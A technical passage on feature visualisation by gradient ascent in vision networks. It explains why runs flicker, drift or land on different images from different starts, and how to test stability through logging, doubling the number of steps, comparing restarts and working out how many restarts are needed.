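The step length α varies greatly between studies. Linse and colleagues used 25 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which typically changes each pixel value by 0.064 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dai and colleagues used 0.1 for 20 steps. On the 64 by 64 colour images their robots received, each step typically changes a pixel value by 0.0009, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical change over all 20 steps is at most 0.018, so the run is likely to stop long before it reaches a peak. A run with steps as long as 25 can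 move further but can't settle as precisely.

A kink can slow a run down even where there is no peak. Consider a sharp ridge,

f(x) = x₂ − 10|x₁|.

The ascent should climb along x₂, but on either side of the ridge the gradient points mostly back across it. A normalised step of 0.1 moves the image by almost 0.1 across the ridge and only 0.01 along it. The ascent therefore takes ten times as many steps as it would if it moved straight along the ridge, and the image flickers throughout.

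### Random transformations that keep the image moving

When a run uses random transformations, the objective is the activation averaged over those transformations, but each step follows the gradient from a single transformed copy of the image. At the image that maximises the average, the average gradient is zero but the individual gradients usually aren't, so the next step moves the image away from the maximum.

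A one-dimensional model shows how far. Let the average objective be −x²/2, and let each gradient contain independent random noise ξ with mean 0 and variance 1. The update is

x ← x + η(−x + ξ) = (1 − η)x + ηξ.

Once the run has forgotten its start, the variance v of x stays the same from one step to the next. It therefore satisfies v = (1 − η)²v + η², which gives

v = η/(2 − η).

The standard deviation is 0.23 at η = 0.1 and 0.16 at η = 0.05. Halving the learning rate reduces the wandering by only about 30%, and to halve the wandering we have to divide the learning rate by about four. With a smaller learning rate, the run takes proportionally longer to approach the peak, and some wandering remains at any constant learning rate.

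The image is thus still moving when the run ends. In this model, two runs at η = 0.1 typically end 0.32 apart even when they hover around the same peak. In a real network the noise depends on the image and differs between pixels, and Adam rescales it, so these numbers illustrate the effect but can't be used to predict its size.

When a run hovers, the activation fluctuates around a steady level. Some of this fluctuation would remain even if the image stopped changing, because each step measures a differently transformed copy. Passing the untransformed image through the network at each step shows how much of the fluctuation comes from changes in the image itself.

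Some recipes transform the image itself instead of a temporary copy. In Dai and colleagues' published procedure, the rescaled, shifted and blurred image becomes the starting point for the next step. Linse and colleagues likewise blur and slightly rotate the image after each update in their regularised runs. These transformations accumulate, so the image keeps moving even where the activation has no gradient. If each step rotated the image by a random angle of typically one degree, 500 steps would rotate it by about 22 degrees, unless the gradient counteracted the rotation.

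### Gradients full of fine detail

*Feature Visualization* reports that gradient ascent on raw pixels produces fine noise even when the learning rate is carefully tuned. In long runs, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear as well, but the noise still dominates. This is partly because of the way convolutional networks shrink an image between layers.

A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, which can produce a grid pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 16 by 16 image and a 2 by 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter's 64 positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else. Its average, 0.5, accounts for a quarter of its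 squared length, and patterns that repeat every two pixels account for the rest. Ascent adds this same grid at every step. Since the first-order gain in activation is proportional to the gradient's squared length, three quarters of that gain comes from the grid.

Larger filters overlap unevenly. With a 3 by 3 filter and a stride of 2, the filter covers some pixels once, others twice and others four times. The general reason is that backpropagation through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution (*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, 2020).

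Networks that generate images often use the same operation to enlarge them, and *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes the checkerboard patterns that appear in their output.

The most extreme case is a 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 2, which both ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain. The filter skips three quarters of its input positions, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only the remaining quarter receives any gradient from it. A parallel path with a larger filter may still pass gradient to the skipped positions, in which case the total gradient is uneven but not zero.

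Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect. The gradient passes only through the most active unit in each block, as *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) explains. If max-pooling is applied directly to four pixels with values 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, ascent brightens only the first, producing an isolated bright dot. If another pixel had started slightly brighter than the first, the dot would have appeared there instead. Average-pooling would give each pixel a quarter of the gradient.

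*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect while studying saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image matters to a network's decision. It followed the gradient back through the layers of a ResNet50 and computed how its strength was split between coarse and fine detail. The share of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the fine detail can't consist only of features the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling left clearly less fine detail in the gradient.

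Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that the filtered gradient predicted small changes in the network's output nearly as well. This suggests that the high frequencies add little information about how the network generally responds to small changes in the image. They can still strongly affect gradient ascent, because it moves the image along the gradient itself.

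Herdt and colleagues found further evidence that the downsampling layers are responsible. They replaced all the strided convolutions except the first with trained substitutes that shrink the image smoothly. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 76.15% to 76.05%, but the saliency maps became less noisy. Two networks can therefore have almost the same accuracy even though one has rougher gradients.

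Random shifts weaken a grid that stays in a fixed position relative to the network. For example, if a linear unit's weights form a checkerboard of 1 and −1, shifting the image by one pixel reverses the sign of the gradient. If odd and even shifts are equally likely, the average gradient is therefore zero. Without shifts, 2,560 steps at η = 0.001 change each pixel by 2.56, more than the range from black to white. Random shifts make most of these steps cancel, so the typical change is 0.001 × √2,560, or about 0.05, which leaves a faint, random checkerboard. Dai and colleagues found that blurring, random shifts and random rescaling together didn't completely remove high-frequency patterns, even though their networks had only two convolutional layers.

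Depth may also make the gradient change erratically between nearby inputs, which is a different problem from a checkerboard pattern within a single gradient. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that in deep ReLU networks without skip connections, gradients look more like white noise as layers are added. Skip connections greatly reduce the effect. If successive gradients were unrelated, a run would wander instead of climbing steadily. However, the analysis applies to networks at initialisation, whereas researchers visualise trained ones.

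*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) treats a ReLU network as a sum over paths. Each path runs from an input to the output through one neuron per layer, and contributes only if all its neurons are active. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, a million paths connect each pixel to the output. Switching off one neuron removes up to 10,000 of them, so the gradient can change abruptly when the image crosses a kink. The paper conjectures that the pattern of active paths largely stabilises during training. If so, there may be a more orderly direction behind the noisy gradient.

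### Slow drift

A run can also be heading steadily for a peak and simply not have arrived, as Olah and colleagues suspected of their own runs in 2017. A peak with a very flat top can cause this. On −x⁴/4, the update is x ← x − ηx³, and from a start at 1 the error after t steps is approximately

x = 1/√(1 + 2ηt).

With η = 0.05, the error is about 0.062 after 2,560 steps. It halves by about step 10,240 and halves again by about step 41,000. On an ordinary curved peak, each halving would take the same number of steps. By step 2,560 the objective is within 0.000004 of its maximum, so its curve looks flat.

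Drift and hovering look alike over a few steps. Over longer intervals, a drifting image keeps getting further from its earlier versions, while a hovering image differs from them by about the same amount whether the gap is 100 or 1,000 steps.

A short run can end at a much lower activation than a longer one. In Linse and colleagues' runs without regularisation on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the average activation of the class being visualised was about 40 after 10 steps and about 300 after 500. When they changed only how the program computed the gradient, 500 steps of the same length reached about 330 on the original network, so the ordinary runs had not reached the highest attainable activation even after 500 steps.

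## Why do different starting points give different images?

Two runs can settle on different images because a unit's activation can have several local maxima, and each starting point leads the ascent to one of them. The images may show the same pattern with different details, different facets of the unit, or unrelated patterns, and each case supports a different conclusion about the unit. Even if every run gives a similar image, the unit may have a facet that none of them reached.

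### Basins of attraction

Suppose an image can contain a coarse pattern with contrast x and a fine pattern with contrast y, both between 0 and 1. A unit responds to either pattern alone but not to the two together:

f(x, y) = x + 1.2y − 3xy.

This activation has two local maximisers, the fine pattern alone (activation 1.2) and the coarse pattern alone (activation 1). The gradient is (1 − 3y, 1.2 − 3x), so once one pattern is strong enough, the ascent starts to remove the other. The line y = x − 0.067 separates the two basins of attraction. With small steps, a run that starts above this line ends at the fine pattern, and one that starts below it ends at the coarse pattern.

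Preconditioning moves this boundary but not the two maximisers. If the ascent moves four times as fast along x, the boundary becomes y = 0.133 + x/2.

| Starting contrasts | Equal speed for both patterns | Coarse pattern four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 56% end at fine, 44% at coarse | 62% end at fine, 38% at coarse |
| All below 0.05 | All end at fine | All end at coarse |

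The bottom row resembles common practice, in which runs start from faint noise. Under either setting, ten restarts would agree perfectly, yet all ten would miss another pattern that activates the unit almost as strongly or more strongly. *Feature Visualization* notes that preconditioning in general can change which local optimum a run reaches, because it can stretch and shrink basins. The Fourier recipe makes coarse structure develop faster, so it may favour coarse patterns in the same way.

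### One pattern with different details

In the mildest cases, the images differ only in details such as position, colour or the number of copies. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, observed this with XDream, a search method for recordings from living brains, where no gradient is available. A generator network turns codes into images, and a genetic algorithm recombines and mutates the codes whose images activate the unit most. Each run uses 500 generations of 20 images.

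The method was tested on units in image classifiers, with ten random sets of starting codes. The standard deviation of the final activation across starts was less than 10% of its value. The final images differed pixel by pixel, but the same colours and shapes recurred.

This is only indirect evidence about gradient ascent, because a population of 20 codes can occupy several basins at once and a mutation can move a code from one basin to another. The generator also restricts the images that any run can produce. The starting point still had some influence in later layers, where final activations were somewhat higher when Xiao and Kreiman started from the photographs that activated a unit most instead of those that activated it least. In an early layer, this choice did not improve the outcome. They infer that 10,000 images are not always enough to reach the global maximum.

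Differences in detail can reveal an invariance, meaning a change to the input that the unit ignores. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate this with complex cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation wherever the light and dark bars fall. The position of the bars is the phase of the pattern. In the simplest model of a complex cell, two filters respond to stripes of phase φ in proportion to cos φ and sin φ, and the cell adds the squares of their responses. Since

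cos²φ + sin²φ = 1,

every phase gives the same activation. Random restarts can then return stripes in many different positions, which correctly suggests that position doesn't matter.

A more realistic model pools several cells with slightly uneven preferences. Its activation stays above 80% of the maximum at every phase but peaks at one. When Cadena and colleagues optimised six images for this model, four converged to that phase. A reader would probably conclude that the unit detects stripes in one position, although its main function is to respond almost equally to stripes in any position.

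They therefore searched for six images at once, each with a fixed length, by maximising

Σᵢ f(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

P(x) is the probability of the image under a model of natural images. The distance d compares the activations that two images produce in the preceding layer, and the minimum is over all pairs of images. Using the average distance would work less well, because three images at one phase and three at the opposite phase would maximise the average without showing any of the phases between. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average activation above a threshold (90% of the maximum for real networks).

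They applied the method to the early and middle layers of VGG-19, an image classifier. For the 256 units of one layer, the smallest distance between two images rose by a factor of 2 to 100, while the activation fell by at most 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights showed much less flexibility, so training must have produced most of it. The largest factors may overstate the effect, because when two ordinary runs end at nearly the same image, the factor is calculated by dividing by a distance close to zero.

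Some of these units responded to a texture at any phase or orientation. Others responded only to a shape in a fixed place, but its colour and size could vary. In ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, the images were less diverse on average and units that responded regardless of phase were much rarer. The range of images that restarts can produce therefore depends on the architecture as well as the training data.

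Two images differ in detail, rather than in facet, if we can gradually change one into the other while the activation stays high. Averaging the two images can be a misleading test of this. Cadena and colleagues averaged all 15 pairs from each set of six images and restored the original length. The shape units remained active, but the activation of the texture units dropped substantially. Averaging stripes of opposite phase cancels them to a flat grey, even though sliding one set towards the other keeps a complex cell active all the way.

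### Different facets of one unit

A class output has to respond to all the different kinds of image in its class. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) looked for these kinds, which they called facets, by choosing the starting images deliberately. For each class, they took about 1,300 training images and recorded the 4,096 activations that each image produced in the seventh layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. They reduced these activations to two dimensions and grouped the images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started gradient ascent from each blurred average.

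The ten starting points produced visibly different images of the same class. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop seen from the car park. For "movie theater", some images showed rows of seats and others showed the building from outside. Hidden units also had facets, although the researchers saw no clear differences in the first two layers. From the third layer upwards, the images differed in pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object. The researchers picked the published examples by hand, so these show that facets exist but not how common they are.

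A blurred starting image can also leave traces in the finished image. The network classified some of the finished "grocery store" images as "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store". Part of what these images show may therefore come from the photographs used to make the starting image.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence of basins. Nguyen and colleagues chose two photographs from different clusters of a class, made eight intermediate images by blending them in varying proportions, and started a run from each image. For the ostrich class, the runs ended either at large ostrich heads against a blue sky or at distant ostriches on a grassy plain, not at a mixture. We would expect this if a boundary between two basins crosses the line of blended images. Even the runs that started from an unblended photograph redrew the details and changed the number of ostriches.

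For other classes, some runs left the facet they started in. For "fishing reel", this happened to the runs from one end of the series. For "bell pepper", runs that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the facets share so many details that the start gives too little guidance, the network never learned to associate the stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers are so common in the training data that their basin is larger and steeper. The experiment doesn't show which is correct, so a run that leaves its starting facet is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to that facet.

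*Feature Visualization* takes a different approach and rewards a set of images for being unlike one another. For each image a, the program computes a Gram matrix Gₐ, whose entry for filters i and j is the product of their responses, summed over all positions in a layer. It then adds the diversity term

−Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

to the objective, where cos is the cosine similarity between two matrices written out as lists. Because the sum runs over positions, moving a pattern sideways hardly changes the matrix. The term gives almost no reward for such shifts, and pushes the images towards different textures or objects instead.

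The images for unit 9 in layer mixed5a of GoogLeNet showed several kinds of ball, while those for unit 55 in layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Both units have facets, but only the balls belong to one obvious concept. A picture of a cat would therefore be a poor summary of unit 55, even if every starting point produced it.

The diversity term can also correct an overly narrow interpretation. An ordinary run for unit 143 in layer mixed4a produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled fur.

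The article warns that optimising the images to differ from one another can add unrelated artefacts, such as eyes. The absence of a detail is therefore more informative than its presence. Eyes in one image may be there only because they make it different from the others, but if an image without eyes still activates the unit strongly, eyes aren't necessary. The images can also differ in unnatural ways, for instance by mixing features of footballs and tennis balls instead of separating the two.

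Researchers have also tried to find facets by switching off some of the network's paths during backpropagation, adding noise to every update, and maximising two units together. For example, maximising a bird class with "apron" and then with "candles" gives two distinct pictures of birds. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues judge that these methods have had limited success, partly because each needs new settings. There is also no agreement on how far apart a method should force two images, or on how to measure that distance.

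We can use real images, without any optimisation, to show that a unit has facets. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, a 2025 paper, describes a channel whose most activating image patches form two visually distinct clusters, with about 54% and 44% of the patches. These percentages depend on how often each kind of patch occurs in the dataset, so they don't measure the sizes of the basins, which depend on the ascent and on how we choose the starts. A facet with 44% of the patches may therefore attract every random restart or none.

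### Patterns that follow the seed

Restarts can also produce images with nothing recognisable in common, as with the raw Stable Diffusion channel described earlier, which gave seed-dependent noise at two time-steps. In that study, by Szokalski and Modrzejewski, the seed sets the whole starting image. They had the diffusion model generate a picture while they amplified the unit they wanted to visualise, a technique called steering, and then began the ascent from that picture. They used five fixed seeds per unit.

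In the preliminary tests, a house-like structure appeared for one channel when steering was weak. It then appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, which showed that it came from the seed and not the channel. Testing five seeds on one channel would have shown only that the house didn't recur.

Latents of a sparse autoencoder for the same layer gave more consistent results. One latent produced diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right across seeds at all three time-steps examined. Another produced a human figure across seeds at two time-steps, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At the third time-step, its activation reached only 1.8, and the images were plain and resembled the steered start.

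The starting images in this experiment came from steering that had already amplified the unit, so they could have created agreement between runs by themselves. This is unlikely for the diagonal latent, because the steered pictures showed no consistent diagonal structure. The researchers could not use random noise instead, because every run ended in noise when they tried it on six channels and six latents. The recurring images therefore show what the ascent finds from a favourable region, but reveal little about the rest of the input space.

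### Seven brain regions, five restarts each

Bladon and Bent compared restarts under identical settings, using five random seeds for each of seven cortical regions, for a total of 35 runs of 3,000 steps. Their target network, TRIBE v2, predicts brain activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the features of a vision transformer trained on video. They optimised a greyscale still image through Fourier coefficients on a 64 by 64 grid. The objective was the average predicted activity in one region, minus the average over the rest of the cortex, minus a small penalty on the coefficients.

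| Region | What the region responds to in people | What recurred across restarts | Best run's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Similar, with slightly more junctions | 0.138 |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Larger structures | 0.179 |
| V4 | Curves, shape fragments, colour patches | Curves two to three times the scale in V1 | 0.292 |
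| MT | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 |
| FFA | Faces | Eyes, noses and jaws in varying arrangements | 0.339 |
| PPA | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 |

The same general type of image recurred within every region but the geometry varied, so the disagreement was mostly mild and over details. The streaks for MT are the most surprising result because the images could not move. Bladon and Bent suggest that the model responds to signs of motion in still pictures.

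An image can recur across restarts for one region without being specific to that region. Images from individual V1 and V2 restarts could not always be told apart, and the V2 image activated V1 slightly more (0.158) than V1's own image did (0.155). The V3 image activated V4 more strongly than it activated V3. Restarts agreed most closely for PPA, but Bladon and Bent were least confident about what the lines in those images meant, because the lines did not look like scenes or buildings.

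In the face region, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so activation is also a poor guide for choosing among restarts. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by inspection, but a researcher who expects faces and picks the most face-like image will find support for that expectation even if the other restarts are ambiguous. Because of the substitute panel mentioned earlier, the published face column shows four ordinary restarts and one chosen example, which may make the faces look more consistent than they would in an unselected set.

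Even identical seeds did not guarantee identical images. The vision transformer ran in half precision, which stores numbers to about three significant digits. A graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes how they are rounded. These small differences made the runs diverge. Such differences grow near a basin boundary. In the two-pattern example with η = 0.01, the gap between two runs on either side of the boundary grows by 3% per step, so a gap of 0.0001 becomes 0.1 in about 230 steps. Bladon and Bent report that the runs still ended at face-like images. However, the differences between their restarts reflect both the seed and rounding, and only repeated runs from one seed could separate the two effects.

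Besides the comparison of greyscale and colour described earlier, they varied the recipe for the face region in two ways:

- Starting at 64 by 64 pixels and moving up to 128 and 256, instead of starting at full resolution, raised a selectivity ratio from 3.59 to 13.33. The ratio divides the activation of the face region by the average over the other regions. In the greyscale setting, these extra stages brought no obvious benefit.
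- Penalising only V4 and MT, instead of the whole remaining cortex, lowered the activation of the face region from 0.339 to 0.289. It also lowered that of MT from 0.19 to 0.05.

The selectivity ratio is fragile because positive and negative predictions for the other regions can cancel, bringing the average close to zero. If we apply the formula to the six other regions in the main results, the ordinary greyscale face image scores about 55, although it came from a single stage at 64 by 64. The high-frequency texture that appeared only in the colour images is better evidence that settings matter.

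Bladon and Bent ran only five restarts per region because they had just one consumer graphics card. If 10% of starts led to a different type of image, five restarts would miss it 59% of the time. If 45% did, all five would still produce the common type about once in 20 attempts. The results therefore support a common type of image for each region but can't rule out another facet that a sizeable share of starts would reach.

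### Why the early runs agreed

Erhan and colleagues observed in 2009 that random starts agreed, and much of the later evidence is compatible with this. Researchers found facets mainly by choosing special starts or rewarding differences, and the 2019 survey still says that random starts often converge to similar results. The later work mostly challenges the inference that this agreement implies a single peak. Cadena and colleagues' complex cell has one highest peak but still responds strongly to every phase.

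Different starting points may have given the same image in early work partly because the data were simple, as Erhan and colleagues suggested when larger patches no longer gave a single optimum. A unit trained on 12-pixel patches can't have separate facets for the inside and outside of a cinema. The 2016 finding that facets become more varied in higher layers is consistent with this explanation, although the two studies used very different networks.

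The starts may explain another part, because pixels drawn between 0 and 1 all share a positive average brightness. Suppose a unit's activation for a patch of 144 pixels is the larger of a·x and b·x, where a and b are two templates of length 1 at right angles to each other. The weights in a average 0.02 and those in b average 0. The average brightness of 0.5 then adds 144 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.44 to a·x and nothing to b·x. The random part of the start typically changes the difference between a·x and b·x by only 0.41. More than 99.9% of runs would begin on a's side of the boundary and end at a, even though b gives the same maximum activation. Reversing the sign of every starting pixel would send almost all of them to b, so a few such runs would test this explanation.

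For units in the sixth and seventh layers of CaffeNet, Nguyen and colleagues started runs from averages of very different photographs and often got the same image. For one unit in the sixth layer, starts made from human faces or vehicles led to something like a turtle with goggles. Because the starts differed so much, this agreement is stronger evidence of a dominant basin than agreement between runs started from similar noise.

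Yet the photographs that activated this unit included turtles, divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The unit may respond to a curved outline that they share, or to several unrelated things. Two methods for locating the responsible pixels did not show which, so even an image that recurs from very different starting points can leave the unit's function unclear.

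## How can an unstable run be detected?

No single measurement shows that a visualisation is stable, because separate tests are needed to check whether each run has settled, whether restarts agree, and whether the result is robust to changes in settings. The tests on a single run come first because they take little compute and because comparing restarts is of little use until they have settled.

None of the studies cited here gives a convergence threshold that other researchers have adopted. Erhan and colleagues gave no number for their stopping rule. Cadena and colleagues ran until the objective converged, up to a maximum of 1,000 steps. Others fixed the number of steps in advance, at 256 (Fel and colleagues), 2,560 (*Feature Visualization*) and 3,000 (Bladon and Bent). In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) visualised directions in the activation space of a ResNet50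 with a public library's default transformations. Their description of the method gives neither a convergence criterion nor a number of restarts. Researchers therefore have to set their own thresholds, preferably from comparison runs.

### What to log during a run

The activation curve isn't enough to detect an unstable run, so we also need to log the norms of the gradient and the image, the relative change in the image, and the share of pixel values at their limits. Each of these measures is misleading on its own.

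A zero gradient can mean a peak or an inactive unit, and the gradient can stay large at a maximum that lies on a kink or at a pixel limit. For example, the two-pixel unit 3x₁ + 4x₂, with pixel values between 0 and 1, has its maximum at (1, 1), where the gradient still has length 5. We therefore leave out every component that would push a pixel past its limit, which reduces the length in this example to 0. If the run uses random transformations, we also average the gradient over 100 transformed copies of the image before measuring its length.

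Gradient lengths also differ between units simply because some units have larger activations. A small change Δx in the steepest direction raises the activation by about ‖∇f‖‖Δx‖. If the change is 1% of the image's length, the activation rises by about G%, where

G = ‖∇f‖ ‖x‖ / f.

This makes units comparable, except where f is close to zero or negative.

The relative change over k steps is

‖x_t − x_{t−k}‖ / ‖x_{t−k}‖.

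A tiny learning rate makes the relative change in the image small even when the image is far from any peak. The relative change also shrinks when the image grows at a constant speed. If every 100 steps add 5 to the image's length, the relative change is 10% when the length is 50 but only 1% when it is 500.

This kind of growth is visible in the image's length if we measure it from mid-grey rather than black. Suppose a pattern around mid-grey doubles its typical contrast from 0.05 to 0.1 per pixel value. The length from mid-grey also doubles, but the length from black rises by only 1.5%, because the grey background accounts for most of that length. The length doesn't reveal changes of content, since two entirely different images can be equally long. This column is constant if the recipe fixes the length.

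A rising share of pixel values at their limits means the limits have begun to determine the contrast. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the best image for a linear unit has every pixel at a limit. A sigmoid keeps pixel values from reaching the limits, so for programs that use one, we count the values within 0.01 of a limit.

### Scoring the finished image again

The last activation in the log may come from a single transformed copy, so we should measure the finished image's activation again, both without any transformation and averaged over perhaps 100 new transformations. The 2017 recipe allows 55 combinations of scale and rotation, not counting shifts.

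A large gap between an image's activation and its average activation over shifts may indicate an unstable run. For a linear unit with checkerboard weights, a matching checkerboard image has the highest activation possible for its norm, but its average activation over odd and even shifts is zero. Its activation therefore depends on its exact alignment with the pixel grid.

We should apply the same 100 transformations to any two images we compare, such as images from different steps of one run. Suppose each image's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across transformations. The standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 0.28 if we draw transformations separately for each image, but falls to 0.09 if both images share the same draws and their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

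A high score without transformations isn't evidence of quality. When Fel and colleagues removed the transformations from the Fourier recipe for FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but the images became less like natural ones on both of their measures.

### Doubling the number of steps

The next test is to continue the run to twice its length and compare the images. The program has to keep the optimiser's internal state when it continues. Otherwise Adam starts afresh, and its first step moves each variable by about the full learning rate even if the gradient is tiny, which creates movement unrelated to the original run.

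Doubling twice is better, because it shows what kind of movement is left. Let D₁ be the distance between the images at steps n and 2n, and D₂ the distance between those at steps 2n and 4n. The ratio D₂/D₁ differs between types of movement:

- about 2 if the image moves in a constant direction at constant speed
- about 1.4 if it wanders at random, since the typical distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps
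- about 1 if it hovers around a peak, or if it grows logarithmically, in which case its length keeps rising
- about 0.7 on a very flat peak such as −x⁴/4
- close to 0 on an ordinary curved peak, unless n is too small for the run to have got near it

A ratio below 1 also gives an estimate of how far the image still has to go. If each doubling moves the image q times as far as the one before, the remaining distance is at most

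D₂(q + q² + q³ + …) = D₂ q/(1 − q).

For q = 0.71, this is 2.4 times D₂, so an image that moved only slightly in the last doubling can still be more than twice that distance from where it will settle. We need to compare the images, not the program's internal variables, which may keep growing after the image has visibly settled.

### Comparing restarts

Once individual runs have settled, we can compare restarts. The obvious measure is the cosine similarity between their pixel values after subtracting mid-grey. It is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones, but it overstates disagreement when two restarts produce the same pattern in different positions.

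Consider an image a of vertical stripes that repeat every L pixels, and a copy b of it, shifted sideways by s pixels. Their similarity is

cos(2πs/L),

and the squared distance between them is

‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖²(1 − cos(2πs/L)).

If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, shifting them by 2 pixels reduces the similarity to 0, the value for unrelated images. Shifting them by 4 pixels swaps light and dark, which gives a similarity of −1 and a distance of 2‖a‖. Unrelated images with the same norm are only about 1.4‖a‖ apart, so the pixel distance between two copies of the same stripes can be larger than the distance between two unrelated images.

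One correction is to slide one image across the other and keep the highest similarity. A Fourier transform computes the similarity at every shift at once. The correction handles changes of position but not of size, orientation or arrangement, such as the rearranged facial features in Bladon and Bent's restarts.

A perceptual measure should rate two images as similar if people would. The Gram-matrix similarity from the diversity term in *Feature Visualization* is a possible substitute, although it wasn't meant to model human judgement. It hardly changes when an image is shifted, but it discards too much information about how features are arranged. Suppose one filter responds with (2, 0, 0) at three positions and another with (0, 1, 0). The products of their responses sum to 0, and the squares sum to 4 for the first filter and 1 for the second. If the second filter's response moves to the third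 position, all these sums stay the same, even though the two features are no longer next to each other. The measure may therefore rate a face and a jumble of its parts as similar. Taking the filters from a different network helps keep the measure from sharing the studied network's weaknesses.

Activations in the studied network can show whether two images excite the unit in the same way. The unit's own activation is not useful for this, because every run is designed to increase it. The distance between activations in the preceding layer, which Cadena and colleagues used, is more informative. However, it compares activations position by position, so a shifted pattern can still count as different. Averaging each channel over positions before measuring the distance removes most of this effect.

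For example, suppose a unit sums three channels of the preceding layer. One restart produces channel averages of (6, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 6, 1). Both give an activation of 7, but the cosine similarity between them is 0.03. The unit is responding to different evidence in the two images, which suggests separate facets. If the pixels had differed but the channel averages had matched, a change of position or detail would be a more likely explanation.

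Fel and colleagues propose three numerical scores for visualisations of output classes. The first is the distance from an image to photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The second, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the whole set of visualisations with a set of photographs. The third is the share of images that six other classifiers assign to the intended class. They consider each score insufficient alone. All three measure realism or recognisability, so a method could score well while producing a different image at every restart. The third score is easy to adapt, though. If another classifier gives the images from most restarts the same label, those images probably share content.

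None of these similarities has a natural threshold. Gram matrices computed from ReLU outputs never have a negative cosine similarity, and sliding one image across another raises the score even for unrelated pictures. We can instead use the similarity between images made for different units in the same layer, with the same recipe, as a baseline. If images from different restarts of one unit are no more alike than that, they don't agree in a way that matters for interpretation. If they are more alike, we can sort them into groups and report the size of each group.

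One start should also run twice, to show how much of the variation comes from rounding and not from the start.

### How many restarts are enough?

Suppose a share p of all starts leads to a certain basin. One restart misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent restarts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To keep this below 5%, we need

n > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which for small p is about 3/p. For p = 0.2 the formula gives 13.4, so we need 14 restarts.

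| Restarts | Chance of missing a basin with 20% of starts | Chance of missing a basin with 10% of starts | Share of starts that other basins could still hold if all restarts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 45% |
| 9 | 13% | 39% | 28% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

The last column gives the largest share of starts that could lead to other basins while all the restarts still reached the same optimum at least 5% of the time. Even with the nine restarts that Erhan and colleagues used, that share is more than a quarter.

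Finding every basin takes more restarts than finding a particular one. If a unit has five basins, each reached from 20% of starts, 14 restarts miss at least one basin about 21% of the time, and we need 21 restarts to bring that below 5%. A picture that appears only once may come from a failed run, so it helps to see each picture twice. We need 22 restarts for a 95% chance of reaching a given 20% basin at least twice.

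The calculation assumes that the starts are drawn independently from the distribution that defines p. If that distribution lies entirely in one basin, as it may for faint noise, more restarts from it will never reach another basin. Some runs should therefore start from other kinds of image, such as stronger noise, noise with its sign reversed, or blurred photographs. We should report these runs separately because each kind of start has its own value of p.

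### Changing one setting at a time

Researchers can test how much the image depends on the optimisation settings by halving and doubling the learning rate, the penalty weight, the resolution and the limit on image length. Each change needs some care to keep the comparison fair.

When an image flickers, the learning rate is the most informative setting to change. Halving it can stop the flicker completely if the steps were too large for a smooth peak. If the run is at a kink or takes steps of fixed length, the jumps shrink by half. Wandering caused by random transformations shrinks by only about 30%. A run with half the learning rate needs twice as many steps to be able to travel as far.

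Changing the penalty weight usually changes the contrast, which doesn't mean that the pattern is unstable, so we rescale images to the same norm before comparing them. Changing the resolution also has a predictable effect. A unit's receptive field covers a fixed number of pixels, so on a larger canvas a channel's pattern takes up a smaller share of the image and has room to repeat. Comparing crops of equal size in pixels is therefore better than shrinking the larger image.

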